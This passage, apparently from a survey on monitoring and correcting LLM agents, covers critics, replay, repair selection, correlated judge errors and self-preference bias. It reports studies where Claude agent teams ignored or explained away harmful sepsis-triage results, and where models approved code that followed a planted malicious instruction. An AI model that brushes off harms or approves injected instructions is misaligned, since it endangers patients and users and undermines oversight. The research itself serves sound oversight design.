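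A reconstruction can pass every check and still differ from the original run in a way that matters later. In one case, two reconstructions of the same run passed every check, but the agent's newest login token happened to be identical to an earlier one in the first reconstruction and not in the second. Liu and Lu then ran a short program that logged out with the newest token and used the earlier one to change a playlist. The app rejected the change in the first reconstruction and accepted it in the second. The original run had never tried this, so its record could not reveal the difference. A correction is meant to make the agent act differently from the original run, so its result may depend on a detail like this.

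Canale and Soulis's results are fairly safe from this problem. Their environment contains no randomness, and any flaw in the restoration would affect both the critic's action and the control. The language model's output is harder to reproduce. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same random seed to a model hosted by another company, none of the four pairs of answers they could compare matched. On a system under their own control, all 34 pairs matched. Researchers replaying a run with a hosted model can therefore compare success rates over several continuations, but they can't reproduce one particular run.

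### Runs that nobody can replay

The greatest obstacle to replaying a run is that an agent's actions can change systems outside it. The system in *Repair or Resample?* restarts the team and feeds it its tools' recorded responses up to the chosen step, without contacting the real services. This works for searching or reading a document. But if the agent had issued a refund, the replay would tell it that the refund had gone through, while the payment company would have no record of it. If the corrected run then tried to cancel the refund, the attempt would fail for a reason unrelated to the diagnosis. Such a replay is sound only if no later step depends on the missing change, the shop can reset the service and safely repeat the action, or the service can restore an earlier state itself.

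Outside services also change on their own. Wikipedia's server answered normally in one original run, but in the replay it rejected the request because it had received too many. Partly for such reasons, the replays reproduced the original failure in only 81 per cent of attempts, which was still better than the 68 per cent achieved by restarting the task from scratch.

Some acts cannot be undone, such as sending an e-mail that a customer has already read. The shop can still safely test whether opening the current policy would have led to the right amount, by replaying steps 2 to 4 and stopping before the payment. To learn how the payment company or the customer would have reacted, it would need a simulation, and the answer would be only as accurate as the simulation.

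Replay also becomes impossible if the developer changes or withdraws the model behind the agent, because the original agent can no longer continue the run. A deployer that wants to test diagnoses after an incident has to save the states, the positions of the random number generators and the exact model version beforehand. It can preserve the model version only if it hosts the model itself or its supplier keeps that version available.

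When a run cannot be replayed, some systems have a model predict what would have happened. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) reports repairs for 555 of 1,299 failed runs. Of these, 201 were for programming tasks and passed when the corrected run was executed. The other 354, almost two thirds, were for mathematics, web research and medical questions, where a model predicted the outcome. A prediction may be the best evidence available about a payment that nobody can repeat, but it comes from a model's reading of the trace, which replay was meant to improve on.

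## Correcting a failing run

A diagnosis of the refund run helps the shop only if it leads to the right payment. A critic that notices the outdated policy at step 2 could try to bring that about in four ways:

- Warn the agent, by adding a message that the policy may have expired.
- Undo the last action, so that the agent goes back to the search results and chooses again.
- Replace the action, by opening the current policy in the agent's place.
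- Start the whole task again with advice, such as an instruction to check the date on every policy.

Replacing an agent's action is harder for a critic than issuing a warning or undoing the action, because the critic has to know what the agent should have done. The other two only require it to suspect that something is wrong.

### What an undo leaves behind

Going back is harder once an agent has acted on the outside world. Suppose the critic notices the error after step 5, and the software restores the team to step 2. The team has no record of the payment, so it opens the current policy and pays €20, and the customer receives €70 in all. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes this danger, in which a restored agent words its repeated request slightly differently and the outside service treats it as new. To prevent this, the software has to record every irreversible action and return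 the recorded result when the agent tries to repeat it. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offer any way of going back.

A restored agent may repeat its mistake. *AgentRewind* (2026) presents a system that restores the agent's context and environment together but keeps information from the failed attempt, which gives the agent a reason to choose differently.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, estimated how often restoring the agents' own state to just before the error would be enough to correct a failed run. They had Claude annotate 95 failed runs by agent teams, most of them from Who&When. Claude judged that restoring the state would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, it judged that the fault lay in a plan, a task description or a rule for stopping, which the restored agents would have followed again.

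Claude also found that something had flagged a problem in 29 of the runs, but that no response had fully removed the error. This is weak evidence about how often corrections work in general, because the collection included only failed runs. If the agents had removed the error, the run would probably have succeeded and been left out.

### An accurate critic that made agents worse

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small critic to predict whether a run in progress would fail. On new tasks it reached an AUROC of 0.94, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

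The researchers then let the critic act on its predictions. Whenever it put the chance of failure above 60 per cent, the software either undid the agent's last action or let the action stand and added a warning. It could do this up to three times per run. The table shows success rates without the critic and with the undo:

| Subject agent | HotPotQA (questions that combine several facts) | GAIA (research tasks with tools) | ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) |
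|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% → 38.0% | 46.7% → 13.3% | 16.1% → 16.6% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% → 53.3% | 18.9% → 14.5% | 5.8% → 7.9% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% → 70.3% | 34.4% → 23.3% | 14.7% → 15.8% |

MiniMax lost 26 points on HotPotQA and 33 on GAIA, although GAIA had only 30 tasks. Warnings did similar damage.

The critic interrupted good runs despite its high AUROC. In one pass through 100 HotPotQA questions, Qwen answered 58 correctly on its own, yet the critic interrupted it three times on each of 78 questions. Qwen had missed only 42, so at least 36 of those 78 were questions it could answer unaided.

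On HotPotQA, all the damage came from cases where the agent would have answered correctly within its first two steps. When asked for a Cantonese slang term for Westerners that can also mean "ghost man", Qwen immediately gave the right answer, *gweilo*, but after three interruptions it gave Chinese characters instead of the English spelling that the question required. MiniMax used up its steps on new attempts, and the share of questions it left unanswered rose from 3 to 46 per cent.

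Being interrupted affected Qwen's success rate more than the timing of the interruptions did. Qwen's success rate was 57 per cent without interruptions, 51 per cent when the critic interrupted it, and 49 per cent when the software interrupted it at random about as often. Replacing the standard warning with a more detailed written explanation raised Qwen's success rate from 50 to 54 per cent but cut MiniMax's from 37 to 25.

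### When stepping in helps

Whether a correction helps on balance depends on three quantities. Let $p$ be the share of tasks that the agent fails on its own, $r$ the share of those failures that the correction turns into successes, and $d$ the share of successes that it turns into failures. Out of $N$ tasks, the correction rescues $Npr$ and spoils $N(1-p)d$. The change in the success rate is therefore

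$$\Delta = p\,r - (1-p)\,d$$

This is positive when $pr > (1-p)d$. Adding $pd$ to both sides gives $p(r+d) > d$, so correction helps only if

$$p > \frac{d}{r+d}$$

Vasudev and colleagues recommend estimating the three quantities in a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks before switching a critic on. In their own pilot, with Qwen on 50 ALFWorld tasks, $p$ was 0.89, $r$ about 0.12 and $d$ about 0.56. The threshold is $0.56/0.68 = 0.82$. Since 0.89 is higher, the correction should help, and the expected gain is

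$$0.89 \times 0.12 - 0.11 \times 0.56 = 0.045$$

or about 4.5 percentage points. On the full set of 202 tasks, the undo gained only 2.1 points and the warning 2.8.

Now suppose that $r$ and $d$ were the same for an agent that fails only 40 per cent of the time:

$$0.4 \times 0.12 - 0.6 \times 0.56 = -0.288$$

Its success rate would fall from 60 to about 31 per cent. The correction would rescue about 5 tasks in 100 and ruin 34.

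In practice $d$ would probably be lower for the better agent, because both $r$ and $d$ depend partly on luck. If the shop reran every task with no critic, some failures would become successes and, on average, as many successes would become failures. An agent that manages only one household task in nine will often fail on a second try at a task it has passed, so the critic may not have caused much of the 56 per cent. But MiniMax's losses on HotPotQA, where it failed only 36 per cent of tasks on its own, show that a fall of this size can happen.

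A small pilot also gives rough estimates. With a success rate of 11 per cent, one pass through 50 tasks yields about five successes from which to estimate $d$. If the shop's agents failed on 4 per cent of tasks, 50 tasks would yield about two failures from which to estimate $r$. The shop would then need a much larger pilot, or a set of tasks on which its agents are known to struggle.

Lowering $d$ is the obvious way to improve a critic. Because the damage on HotPotQA came so early, Vasudev and colleagues advise against intervening in the first two steps. Waiting is not always better, though. On ALFWorld, Qwen succeeded 4.3 per cent of the time when the undo was restricted to later steps, compared with 5.8 per cent on its own.

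The live critics in Canale and Soulis's tests seem to have kept $d$ near zero, which makes almost any $r$ worth having. They supplied a specific action and could intervene only once, which was probably less confusing to the agent than a vague warning repeated three times.

Even a critic that never interrupts a good run is limited by how well the agent uses its second chance. Vasudev and colleagues estimate that such a critic would have added 4 to 8 points on HotPotQA, while running each task twice and always keeping the better result would have added 7 to 11. The second estimate is also an upper bound, because it assumes someone can always tell which result is better. Running a task twice also suits answering questions better than issuing refunds, since a shop may end up paying the same refund twice.

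### The same risk, a different remedy

The formula describes an average over many tasks, but a critic has to decide about one run at a time. Suppose it puts the refund run's chance of failure at 95 per cent both just before step 5 and just after it. A warning before the payment could still save the run, while a warning afterwards comes too late. For a single decision, what matters is the difference

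$$\tau(h) = Q_{\text{intervene}}(h) - Q_{\text{continue}}(h)$$

where $h$ is the run so far and each $Q$ is the expected value of the outcome after deducting costs. The predicted risk of failure tells the critic only about the second term.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, measured both terms in ALFWorld. They restored runs to the same point and tried three options: letting the agent continue, handing the task to an expert, and giving up. Among runs with a predicted risk above 70 per cent, handing over was the best choice in 46 per cent of cases and giving up in 48 per cent. Runs best handed over and runs best abandoned were mixed along the risk scale, so no threshold could separate them. Making the risk scores more accurate as probabilities did not help, because it left the runs in the same order.

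It did help to train the controller, the program that decides when to step in, on the results of stepping in. On 300 new tasks, this controller handed 35 per cent of runs to the expert, GPT-5.4, and the agent succeeded on 45 per cent of the tasks. A controller trained to predict failure handed over 48 per cent of runs, and the agent succeeded on 37 per cent of the tasks. The gains were small on two sets of reasoning questions, so the method is most useful where some failing runs can still be saved and others cannot.

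### Warnings to coding agents at Meta

Most of these experiments use simulated tasks, but *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a warning system for coding agents that thousands of developers use at Meta. A critic reads the trace at regular intervals while the agent keeps working. If the critic finds the agent stuck in a loop, misusing a tool or ignoring its instructions, it inserts guidance that the developer doesn't see.

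An AI judge classed 91 per cent of the 5,194 runs with a single warning as recovered. Nanda and colleagues count a run as recovered if the agent stopped the particular misbehaviour and made progress over the next 15 steps. A recovered run can still fail, for example if the agent stops repeating a failed command but writes the wrong program. Some agents would also have recovered without help, and the researchers noticed cases where the guidance arrived after the agent had corrected itself.

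A 15-day trial gives better evidence because Meta used the warnings in only half of its live traffic and compared the two halves. With warnings, engineers had to step in 4.2 per cent less often per session, and agents used 5.3 per cent fewer tokens. These figures include any disruption the warnings caused, so the net effect appears to be positive but far smaller than a 91 per cent recovery rate suggests. Neither figure measures whether the finished code was correct. The researchers also read a sample of the runs that did not recover, most often because the agent had ignored the guidance.

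### Replacing one wrong answer with another

An agent that takes a warning seriously still has to find the right answer. Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026) studied this in *Detection Without Correction*, using five models on mathematics and science questions. A model either reviewed its own answer or debated with two copies of itself. They took every change of answer as a sign that the model had detected an error. In each of 14 combinations of model, question set and method, between 53 and 94 per cent of the new answers were wrong.

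Whether revising answers lowers accuracy depends on more than the share of revisions that are wrong. When copies of GPT-4.1 debated competition mathematics problems, 84 per cent of their changes led to a wrong answer, yet accuracy rose from 37 to 45 per cent. Most of the first answers had been wrong, so there were relatively few correct answers to lose, and a majority vote among the copies probably helped. When GPT-4.1 reviewed its own answers to graduate-level science questions, only 66 per cent of its changes were wrong, but accuracy fell from 66.5 to 64.5 per cent.

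The condition for a helpful correction explains the second result. GPT-4.1 changed about 22 per cent of its science answers, and about a third of the changes were right, which should have raised accuracy by 7.4 points. Since accuracy instead fell by 2 points, the review must have lost about 9.4 points, mainly by spoiling correct answers. That gives an $r$ of about 0.22, a $d$ of about 0.14 and a threshold of 0.39. GPT-4.1's failure rate before the review was 0.335, slightly too low for the review to help. Nilayam and colleagues report that fewer than 2 per cent of the changes spoiled a correct answer. This is hard to reconcile with the fall in accuracy, although answers their software could not read may explain part of the gap.

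These models had no tools and received no new facts between their first and second answers. An agent that can run a test or open the current policy has a better chance of replacing a wrong answer with a right one.

### Why a successful rerun proves little

Restarting the task is the simplest correction, and it can succeed without fixing the cause of the failure. Suppose the policy agent opens the old policy in 30 per cent of runs. After a wrong refund, the shop restarts the task, the agent happens to open the current policy, and the customer gets €20. Both files are still in the folder, so the next customer faces the same 30 per cent risk. At least one of three attempts would succeed 97 per cent of the time, so a repair method that only restarts the task up to three times would seem almost perfect.

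*Repair or Resample?* compares restarting with correcting a single step, through its replay system SymTrace, on the 536 failures in SymFail.

| Method | Attempts allowed | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Restart without advice | 3 | 6.90% |
| Restart after the agents reflect on their failed answer | 3 | 4.29% |
| Restart with advice from a critic | 3 | 3.73% |
| Resume from a random step | 1 | 3.73% |
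| Resume from the last step | 1 | 1.31% |
| Correct the run at a suspicious step | 1 | 20.15% |

The last method uses fixed rules and an AI judge to check for four symptoms after each step: breaking a constraint, repeating actions without progress, leaving an error unresolved, and acting against the plan. If the judge's suspicion is high enough, the software stops the run, returns to that step and gives the agent an instruction suited to the symptom. For example, it shows an agent stuck in a loop what it has already tried and what remains.

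Resuming from a random step is the fairest comparison because it also gives the agents one new attempt from partway through the run. The difference of about 16 points is too large to attribute to chance. The random restarts had neither a better-chosen step nor a useful instruction, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

Restarting a failed run with advice from a critic worked no better than restarting without it. The critic saw only the failed output, and its advice went to a run that began from scratch, where the agents might never encounter the same problem. Even the best method left four out of five failures unrepaired.

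### Trying out a diagnosis

*DoVer*, which Ma and colleagues built to test diagnoses by acting on them, also repairs some of the failed runs. An AI model splits each failed run into trials, each beginning with a new plan. *DoVer* then tests a separate diagnosis for each trial by making a change and letting the agents continue three times.

On web research tasks, 18 to 28 per cent of the continuations succeeded, depending on the task set, compared with 49 per cent on mathematics problems. Ma and colleagues had no control in which the agents continued from the same point without the change, so these figures include successes that would have happened anyway.

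*DoVer* also tested giving feedback at the end of the run, after which either the model revised its answer or the agents got one more round. Neither approach repaired any of 26 failures. The comparison favours *DoVer*'s own method, which tried about four changes per failure with three continuations each, but the result is consistent with *Repair or Resample?*, where advice also worked poorly. One possible reason is that the original mistake can be many steps back by the end of a long run.

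A failed correction can also show that a diagnosis was wrong. In one task, the agents had to find a particular train's scheduled arrival time. The diagnosis was that the web-browsing agent had failed to find a data file, so *DoVer* told it to open the file. The agent did so, and the run failed again, because the agent had already had that file open the first time.

In other cases, the agent could not carry out the change. One instruction told the web-browsing agent to jump to the bottom of a page, which none of its tools could do. The researchers added a tool for this and improved the handling of PDF files, and *DoVer* could then repair three cases that had been unclear before. More advice would have done little to help a single run here, and better tools also benefit every later run.

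### Repairs chosen for a different agent

Testing corrections takes time and money, which is a reason to test them with a stronger or more convenient model than the one in use. Liao and Liang (2026), in *Repairs for Whom?*, measured how much worse this makes the corrections for the agent that has to continue from them. They took failed runs by a small agent, Qwen2.5-7B, and prepared about six alternative actions at each of three points in every run. A model then continued five times from each alternative, and they picked the alternative with the largest gain over the original action.

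Repairs chosen using trial runs by Qwen2.5-14B, a larger model, worked less well for the 7B agent than repairs chosen using the agent's own trial runs. In ALFWorld, the agent's probability of success was 25 percentage points lower. In WebShop, a simulated online store, its reward was 0.07 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. The WebShop loss was smaller mainly because the choice of repair mattered less there. That loss was 45 per cent of the gain from careful selection over random choice, compared with 36 per cent in ALFWorld.

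A stronger model can succeed from points in a run where a weaker one needs help. In one ALFWorld run, the best repair for the 7B agent was going to the fridge at the first step. The 14B model succeeded from that point without help, so in its trials that repair appeared worthless and going to the fridge at step 20 looked best.

More trials with the larger model improved the choices only slowly. Twenty trials per alternative led to choices about as good as those from a single trial by the 7B agent itself. The two models also sometimes needed different repairs. Liao and Liang ran new trials on 37 failures where the models' best repairs had differed, and in 8 of them each model clearly did better with its own best repair.

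An improved version of the same agent was even worse at choosing repairs. The researchers trained the 7B agent for one round on repairs that had worked, then used the new version to choose repairs for the old one. The loss was 0.55 to 0.60, more than twice that of the 14B model. The new version needed no repair at most of the points where the old one had needed one, so its trials showed little difference between useful and useless repairs.

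Critics that only read the log can go wrong in the same way. On a smaller set of ALFWorld failures, an AI judge that read each log and chose a repair without running any trials had a loss of 0.53. It could not tell from the log what was inside closed containers. When given that information, the judge still had a loss of 0.19, because it often chose the right action at the wrong point in the run.

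All the deployed agents in the study were small models with freely available weights, and each repair changed only one step. The loss was just 0.03 on a customer-service simulation, but few repairs there made much difference, so the result neither confirms nor rules out the problem.

A few trials with the right agent avoid most of the loss. In the main ALFWorld test, three trials per alternative worked almost as well as five. If a supplier replaces the model, the deployer has to check which of the tested corrections the new model still needs.

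## Errors that the critic and the subject agent share

A shop that doubts its critic can add a second one. How much this helps depends on whether the two critics overlook the same faults. Suppose each misses a share $q$ of the faults, and their misses have a correlation of $\rho$, where 0 means that they are independent and 1 that both critics always miss the same faults. Then

$$P(\text{both miss}) = q^2 + \rho\,q(1-q)$$

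If two critics each miss 10 per cent of faults and their misses are independent, both miss 1 per cent of faults. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss $0.01 + 0.5 \times 0.09 = 0.055$, or 5.5 per cent. The second critic then catches 45 per cent of the faults the first missed, instead of 90 per cent.

False alarms overlap in the same way. In the earlier example with 100,000 runs, an independent second critic raised precision from 29 to 89 per cent. If the two critics' flags had a correlation of 0.5 on both sound and faulty runs, the second critic would confirm about 2,570 of the 4,900 false alarms, and precision would rise only to 43 per cent.

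A critic can share errors with the subject agent. For example, if it has to work out the correct refund itself and makes the same mistake as the agent, it will approve the wrong payment.

### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. When two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time in a set of 71 models, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong options at random. In a set of 349 models, the figures were 42 per cent and 13 per cent. Even unrelated models would match more often than random picking predicts, because some wrong options are more tempting than others.

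Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, but in the set of 71 this added only 2 percentage points. Accuracy mattered more, as raising one model's accuracy by a standard deviation added 5 to 6 points. Two strong models from different companies may therefore share more errors than two weak ones from the same company. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

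The study also used some models to mark the answers of others. A critic gave credit for wrong answers that matched its own, which inflated the scores of models less accurate than the critic, especially those from the same company as the critic.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the similarity between models with a score that corrects for accuracy, since two good models will often agree just by being right. The score works like kappa, but it sets chance agreement at the level two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach. It also calculates observed agreement using the probabilities the models assign to each option. If two models are each right 80 per cent of the time on questions with four options, the chance agreement is $0.8^2 + 0.2^2/3 = 0.653$. If their observed agreement is 80 per cent, their similarity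 is 0.42.

Goel and colleagues had nine models mark free-text answers to 8,707 difficult questions without seeing the solutions. Each gave higher marks to models more similar to itself. After the researchers controlled for the accuracy of the model being marked, the correlation between similarity and marks was still between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged a small model from its own family to be 71 per cent correct and Llama-3.1-70B to be 67 per cent correct, although on the multiple-choice version the small model had scored 41 per cent and Llama 51 per cent. The researchers also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

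A larger panel doesn't solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families label pairs of sentences, for example by deciding whether one follows from the other. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, and a standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

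$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} = 2.2$$

where $k$ is the number of critics and $\bar\phi$ their average correlation. Adding more critics with the same correlation could never bring the total above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item. When all nine gave the same label, it was correct 91 per cent of the time.

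The majority vote was right on 72.0 per cent of these items and the best single model on 71.8 per cent. On two similar tests, the best single model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, against 90.5 per cent for the best model. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. These comparisons slightly understate the value of panels, because an operator without labelled cases can't know in advance which model is best.

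Agreement between critics also does not show that they are right. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) finds some shared errors without labels by looking for contradictions in models' answers. The method misses shared errors that are consistent with everything else the models say. If two critics both believe that late delivery earns a 25 per cent refund, they will approve the €50 refund, give the same reason for it and never contradict themselves.

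### Critics that favour their own model or vendor

A critic might also prefer an answer because its own model, or a related one, wrote it. This bias is hard to measure because a strong model that prefers its own answers may be choosing the better ones.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether critics favour their own model family by holding the answers constant and changing the critic. Models from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compared answers in pairs. Qwen critics gave Qwen's answers 62.0 per cent of the available support, while critics from the other three families gave the same answers 54.4 per cent on average. Critics in all four families supported their own family's answers more than outside critics did, by between 3.4 points for Llama and 8.4 for Gemma, and the gap persisted in a comparison with human ratings. The simpler method of comparing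 a critic's support for its own family with its support for others would have made Qwen look heavily biased and Yi almost neutral, because Qwen's answers were better.

Critics may prefer text from their own family largely because it is more predictable to them. The measured effect shrank by 61 per cent when the researchers accounted for predictability. The order of the answers was a bigger source of error than family. Critics changed their verdict in 55 per cent of cases when the same two answers appeared in the opposite order.

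Other studies disagree about how common the bias is. After controlling for quality, *Play Favorites* (2025) found it in GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, hardly any in weaker Claude models, and the opposite bias in Llama 3 8B. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every critic ranked its own medical answers higher than outside critics did. Revealing which model had written each answer slightly reduced the bias, so hiding the names does little to correct it.

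Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that uncertainty explains most of the reported bias of models toward their own answers. A model that can't solve a problem will also struggle to judge which of two solutions is better, and may vote for its own wrong answer by chance. They therefore compared how readily a model votes for its own wrong answer with how readily it votes for another model's equally wrong answer to the same question. When they repeated four earlier studies, uncertainty accounted for 90 per cent of the self-preference they measured, and about half of the results lost statistical significance.

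The self-preference that remained under the new measure was larger in some of the more capable models. On a set of everyday requests, Qwen2.5-3B gave its own inferior answers a 41 per cent chance of winning, but none of this counted as self-preference. Qwen2.5-32B gave its own inferior answers a 22 per cent chance, and about half of that counted as self-preference.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) likewise found no significant self-preference among ten critics after allowing for the quality of the work and for two critics that barely distinguished good work from bad. Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, gave models identical answers and changed only the stated author. Models rated an answer 0.1 points higher on a seven-point scale when told it was their own. In a related test, 34 models corrected every wrong answer regardless of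 the stated author, but the errors were too easy for the test to reveal any difference.

A bias of a few points in a critic's scores could decide a close comparison between two vendors' agents, so neither vendor should supply the only critic. When a critic is looking for faults in a single agent's runs, the errors it shares with that agent are a greater concern than this bias.

### The same claim under another label

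Telling a model that it wrote a text has little effect, but showing it the text as part of its own earlier work can have a large one. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) inserted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's recorded reasoning. They kept only the tasks on which the model continued without correcting the claim, then asked it to audit its reasoning and name any error. In the other versions of the test, they also repeated the claim word for word, labelled as a user message, a tool's output or a stored memory entry.

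The table shows how often the model said that the claim was wrong:

| Model and task | Own reasoning only | Repeated as user message | Repeated as tool output | Repeated as memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, arithmetic | 17% | 43% | 43% | 70% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, arithmetic | 0% | 60% | 3% | 87% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, logic | 0% | 93% | 27% | 77% |
| GPT-4o, arithmetic | 40% | 90% | 87% | 83% |
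| Claude Sonnet 4, arithmetic | 53% | 93% | 90% | 93% |
| gpt-oss-20B, arithmetic | 77% | 93% | 80% | 93% |

Relabelling produced a significant gain of 23 to 93 points in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task. Repetition alone doesn't explain the gain, because Qwen's rate rose by only 7 points when Chen and colleagues repeated the claim inside the model's own reasoning.

Relabelling led the models to name the error more often but hardly changed their final answers. The models often reached the right result without mentioning that the earlier claim was false, so a trace can end correctly and still contain an error that the agent never withdrew. Each figure rests on about 30 tasks, and most of the models are old. Newer models that reason at length had less to gain, since gpt-oss-20B already caught 77 per cent of the errors without relabelling.

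*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in ten models that rated their own actions. In a fresh conversation, a model's ratings separated working code from faulty code almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the model was asked for the rating later in the conversation where it had written the code, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the code in one reply. Its ratings rose mainly for faulty code. In another test, models were five times as likely to approve code that followed a planted malicious instruction. Longer reasoning did not consistently help.

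Developers could easily miss this. The rating model scored 0.99 in every format on code written by another model, so a test with a fixed set of examples would have shown no problem.

Together these results favour a critic that starts in a fresh session and receives the trace as outside material. The critic can be the same model as the subject agent, but its instructions should not tell it to trust the trace. When Chen and colleagues added one sentence telling Qwen to treat the stored memory as true and not to verify it, the share of wrong claims it adopted rose from 3 to 70 per cent.

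### What a different model adds

A fresh session can't give a critic knowledge that its model lacks. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested whether a fresh session improves review, using 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that were written by Claude Opus 4.6 and contained 150 planted errors. Review in a fresh session was not significantly better than review in the original conversation.

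Changing the model helped more. Two fresh reviews by Claude found 42.7 per cent of the errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7 per cent. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so some of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. The lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash was no better than Claude at checking Claude's work. Song could not verify that all the Claude review records were unedited, which makes the comparison less reliable.

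Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, had models check solutions to problems in mathematics, logic and general knowledge. They measured how much a critic helps by the formula

$$\text{gain} = \text{precision} - \text{accuracy of the solver}$$

where precision here means the share of accepted solutions that are correct. If a solver is right 60 per cent of the time and 75 per cent of the solutions its critic accepts are right, the gain is 15 points. Critics from a different family brought the largest gains, and models checking their own work brought the smallest. Models that were better at solving the problems were also more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families.

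A critic from another vendor is therefore a sensible default if it is at least as capable as the alternative. The operator still can't treat its verdict as independent, because of the correlations that Kim and Kohli measured. A program that compares the payment with the current policy doesn't share a language model's errors, though it will repeat any mistake in the policy it receives.

### Agents that leave the checking to others

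Agents can also overlook the same fault because each treats it as another agent's job. Social psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues looked for it in teams of Claude models.

In their main task, the agents built a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had two goals: to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 of them. Even with no unnecessary treatment, the average cost would be

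$$\frac{27 \times 4000 + 73 \times 500}{100} = 1445$$

dollars. Since no program could meet both goals, the agents had to choose between patients' safety and cost.

In some runs, a single agent did the whole job, and in others, a manager agent divided it among eight programming agents, all using the same model. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five models. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

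The researchers then changed how the teams worked. Code review by separate agents, fellow programmers or the manager did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to focus on the safety of the whole system. A group chat partly helped some models. The researchers also tried naming one programmer as safety lead, who checked the finished system and could change anyone's code, and having the manager write a document at the start setting out the safety requirements for the whole system.

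The second task involved a program that recommends news articles, where the most popular articles were mostly misinformation. The table gives the improvement in the safety score over an ordinary team, estimated across all five models. For the first task, the score is the share of sepsis cases caught, and for the second, it is the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

| Arrangement | Sepsis, in points | News, in points |
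|---|---|---|
| Single agent | +24.1 | +12.4 |
| Team with group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Team with safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Team with safety document | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Team with both lead and document | +31.8 | +8.5 |

Only the combination of lead and document worked reliably. The lead alone did as well as a single agent on sepsis but had almost no effect on news, and the document alone gave smaller and less consistent gains. In a third set of tests, agents wrote business proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. There, an independent ethics lead alone raised Opus 4.1 teams above the single agent's ethics score, and adding the document helped further.

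To see why the teams did worse, Srinivasan and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the traces and note, with supporting quotations, whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed harmful results and tried to fix them. Teams tested less and noticed less harm, and when their agents did notice it, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or say that somebody else should deal with it. These differences statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the single agent's advantage on sepsis but only 16 per cent on news, which could be chance, so diffusion of responsibility explains the sepsis result much better. Because the researchers observed these behaviours rather than assigning them, even the sepsis figure does not prove what caused the gap.

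The safety document probably made each agent more cautious in its own part of the work, but it did not make the agents test more.

All the agents were Claude models, and other vendors' models may divide responsibility differently. Still, the payment agent in the refund team behaved much like these programmers when it checked the sum and left the percentage to its colleagues. The shop could write down that every payment must follow the current policy, and make one agent responsible for checking payments against that policy, with the power to stop them.

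### Testing a critic

When the critic and the subject agent make the same error, they don't disagree, so the operator has to test the critic against faults the operator knows about from another source. *Who&When Pro* creates such faults by inserting errors into sound runs, and the shop could do the same with an expired policy, a wrong customer or a skipped check. It would then mix the failed runs with ordinary ones and count how many of the failures the critic flags.

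Suppose the critic catches all 60 planted faults. If its true miss rate were $m$, it would catch all 60 with probability $(1-m)^{60}$. The highest miss rate that would still produce such a result 5 per cent of the time is

$$m = 1 - 0.05^{1/60} = 0.049$$

A perfect score on 60 faults is thus compatible with a miss rate of up to about 5 per cent. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of faults. To lower it to 1 per cent, the shop would need 299 faults and no misses. If the 60 faults are 20 each of three kinds, the limit for any one kind is 14 per cent.

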